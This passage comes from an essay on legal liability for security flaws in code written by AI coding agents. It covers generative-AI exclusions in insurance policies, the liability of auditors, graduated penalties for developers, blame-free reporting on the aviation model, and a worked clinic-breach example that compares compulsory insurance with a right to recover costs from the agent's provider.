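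For now, many insurers seem more interested in avoiding the risk. In the US, Verisk's ISO unit, which has no connection with the standards body, writes standard wording for general liability policies. In January it made three exclusions for generative AI available, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, summarises from Verisk's description:

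| Form | What it excludes if generative AI gave rise to the loss |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed to use these forms or their own versions. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that a later review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records across 49 states. The headline goes too far, because regulatory filings don't show how many customers' policies include the exclusion. In July a lawyer told Jergler that it was too early to know how widely insurers would use the forms.

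The clinic's breach would more naturally fall under cyber insurance or errors-and-omissions cover, which pays for professional mistakes. AI exclusions are spreading through errors-and-omissions policies too, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

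Code illustrates Doyle's concern. If an agent wrote one function among thousands, an insurer could argue that a loss arose from generative AI, and the company might not know where the function came from. An exclusion based on origin gives developers another reason to remove AI tags. Making cover depend on whether the company tested the product would be fairer and easier to verify.

Insurers are starting to offer separate cover for AI liability. In November, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized firms that covers liability for AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

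Insurers do have a good reason for caution. With the invented figures above, an insurer of 10,000 flawed applications would expect about 100 claims, or $5 million. If the breaches were independent, it would rarely see more than 130 claims. But if one attacker exploited the shared default everywhere, all 10,000 customers could claim at once, for a total of $500 million. An insurer has to know which agents its customers use, and may need to limit its total coverage for code from any one agent.

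### Auditors who certify carelessly

If companies rely on an auditor's certificate, the auditor should answer for issuing it carelessly. European courts considered this kind of liability after PIP, a French breast implant manufacturer, secretly used industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed PIP's quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the products, but must act on evidence that a product may not comply. French appeal courts found TÜV negligent in 2021.

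Unlimited liability could drive code auditors out of the market. Suppose a firm charges $25,000 to audit a library used in 500 products, and each product could suffer a $200,000 breach. The firm would risk $100 million for that fee. It might refuse the work or write a certificate too vague for anyone to rely on.

A narrower rule would make auditors liable only for tests they claimed to have done but skipped or did carelessly. The law could cap damages at, say, 20 times the fee, except when an auditor deliberately lied. An auditor who honestly reported that nobody tested the booking product would owe nothing for a flaw in it. The company would still have to compensate the patients, so it would have a reason to keep checking its code after buying a certificate.

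### Consequences in steps

Most failures deserve a correction, not a fine. The consequences could increase as follows:

| Consequence | When it fits | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the change and name the rule it broke | An ordinary mistake before merge | The maintainer |
| Order a repair and a new test | A flaw in released code | The auditing office or a customer |
| Require a second reviewer, or turn off automatic approval | Several similar mistakes | The project or hosting site |
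| Remove the right to merge | Repeated unread approvals, or refusal to cooperate | The project |
| Withdraw the release | A serious flaw that remains open | The hosting site |
| Fine | A business that ignores an order or lies to an auditor | A regulator |

The developer should receive a notice before facing any consequence beyond a rejected change. The notice should identify the version and the rule, and explain how to reproduce the failure. The developer could then have 14 days to repair the code or show that the rule doesn't apply, for instance because the library's documentation tells callers to check permission. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear any appeal. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the hosting site should withdraw the release first and hear the developer's response within a day or two.

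A scanner's alarm alone should never trigger a penalty, because most of the developers it flags may have done nothing wrong.

Some protections don't require deciding who is at fault. Romanchuk and Bondar note that regulators of high-frequency trading introduced circuit breakers after automated trading had outpaced human oversight. A software project could likewise pause all merges by agents if, say, it had to undo 3 of the last 100.

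Volunteers need gentler treatment than businesses. A volunteer maintainer who doesn't answer a notice may be ill or busy, and owes nobody a reply. The hosting site could mark the version as having failed its audit without punishing the maintainer.

Penalties should also depend on conduct rather than luck. Two developers who skip the same permission check have been equally careless, even if attackers find only one of the flaws. Compensation, however, should depend on how much harm the victims suffered.

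### Punishment or blame-free reporting?

Fear of punishment makes people careful, but it also makes them hide mistakes that others could learn from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes writers who reject responsibility centred on blame in favour of responsibility based on the duties that come with a role. Reporting a flaw promptly could be one of those duties.

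Aviation has a system of this kind. Since 1976, US pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA is not the regulator and cannot impose penalties. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or people the regulator has found in violation in the previous five years.

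A similar system for code could record the agent's version, the instruction it was given and the flaw in its code. A single report of a missing permission check would reveal little, but thirty reports about the same version would suggest that it omits the check by default. This pattern might be noticed before attackers found the flaw in 10,000 applications.

The comparison with aviation is limited because pilots hold licences and use their real names, while a developer can open a new account in minutes. A developer could also report a flaw every week without ever starting to read their code. Aviation's exclusions for deliberate and repeated violations would help with known developers, and a hosting site could offer protection only to established accounts.

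Developers who promptly report honest mistakes should not be penalized. Concealment, false statements and refusal to repair should bring the consequences in the table above. Reporting a mistake must not take away the patients' right to compensation or to be told that someone copied their records.

### The clinic case under two designs

Under the two strongest designs, the company must compensate the people harmed. In one, the company is strictly liable and must carry insurance. The other adds a right for the company to recover part of the money from the agent's provider when a default contributed to the harm. Both would need new legislation in most places.

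With insurance alone, the company would owe the full €200,000 given earlier for the clinic's breach, and its contract with the clinic could not reduce that amount. The insurer would pay all but perhaps €10,000, then ask why nobody had tested whether one patient could open another's record. It could require that test before renewing the policy. The freelancer would have to explain the function, and the maintainer would receive a notice and, ideally, a ready-made fix from the company. Neither would owe damages for an honest mistake.

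With a right of recovery, the clinic and its patients would receive the same money just as quickly. The insurer would then obtain the freelancer's session record and rerun the freelancer's request to the agent 100 times. If the agent left out both the check and a warning in 70 runs, the provider might have to reimburse the insurer for half, or €100,000. If it did so in two runs, the insurer would bear the whole cost.

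Proving this might cost €30,000, which is worth spending on a €100,000 claim but not on a €10,000 one. An insurer with 50 clients affected by the same default could prove it once and recover for all of them. A small clinic without insurance probably couldn't afford to try.

Legislators should start with compulsory insurance, because it doesn't depend on session records that may no longer exist. A right of recovery would become practical once providers had to keep those records and old versions of their agents. That right would matter most to the medical practice that builds its own system with an agent and so has no vendor to compensate it.
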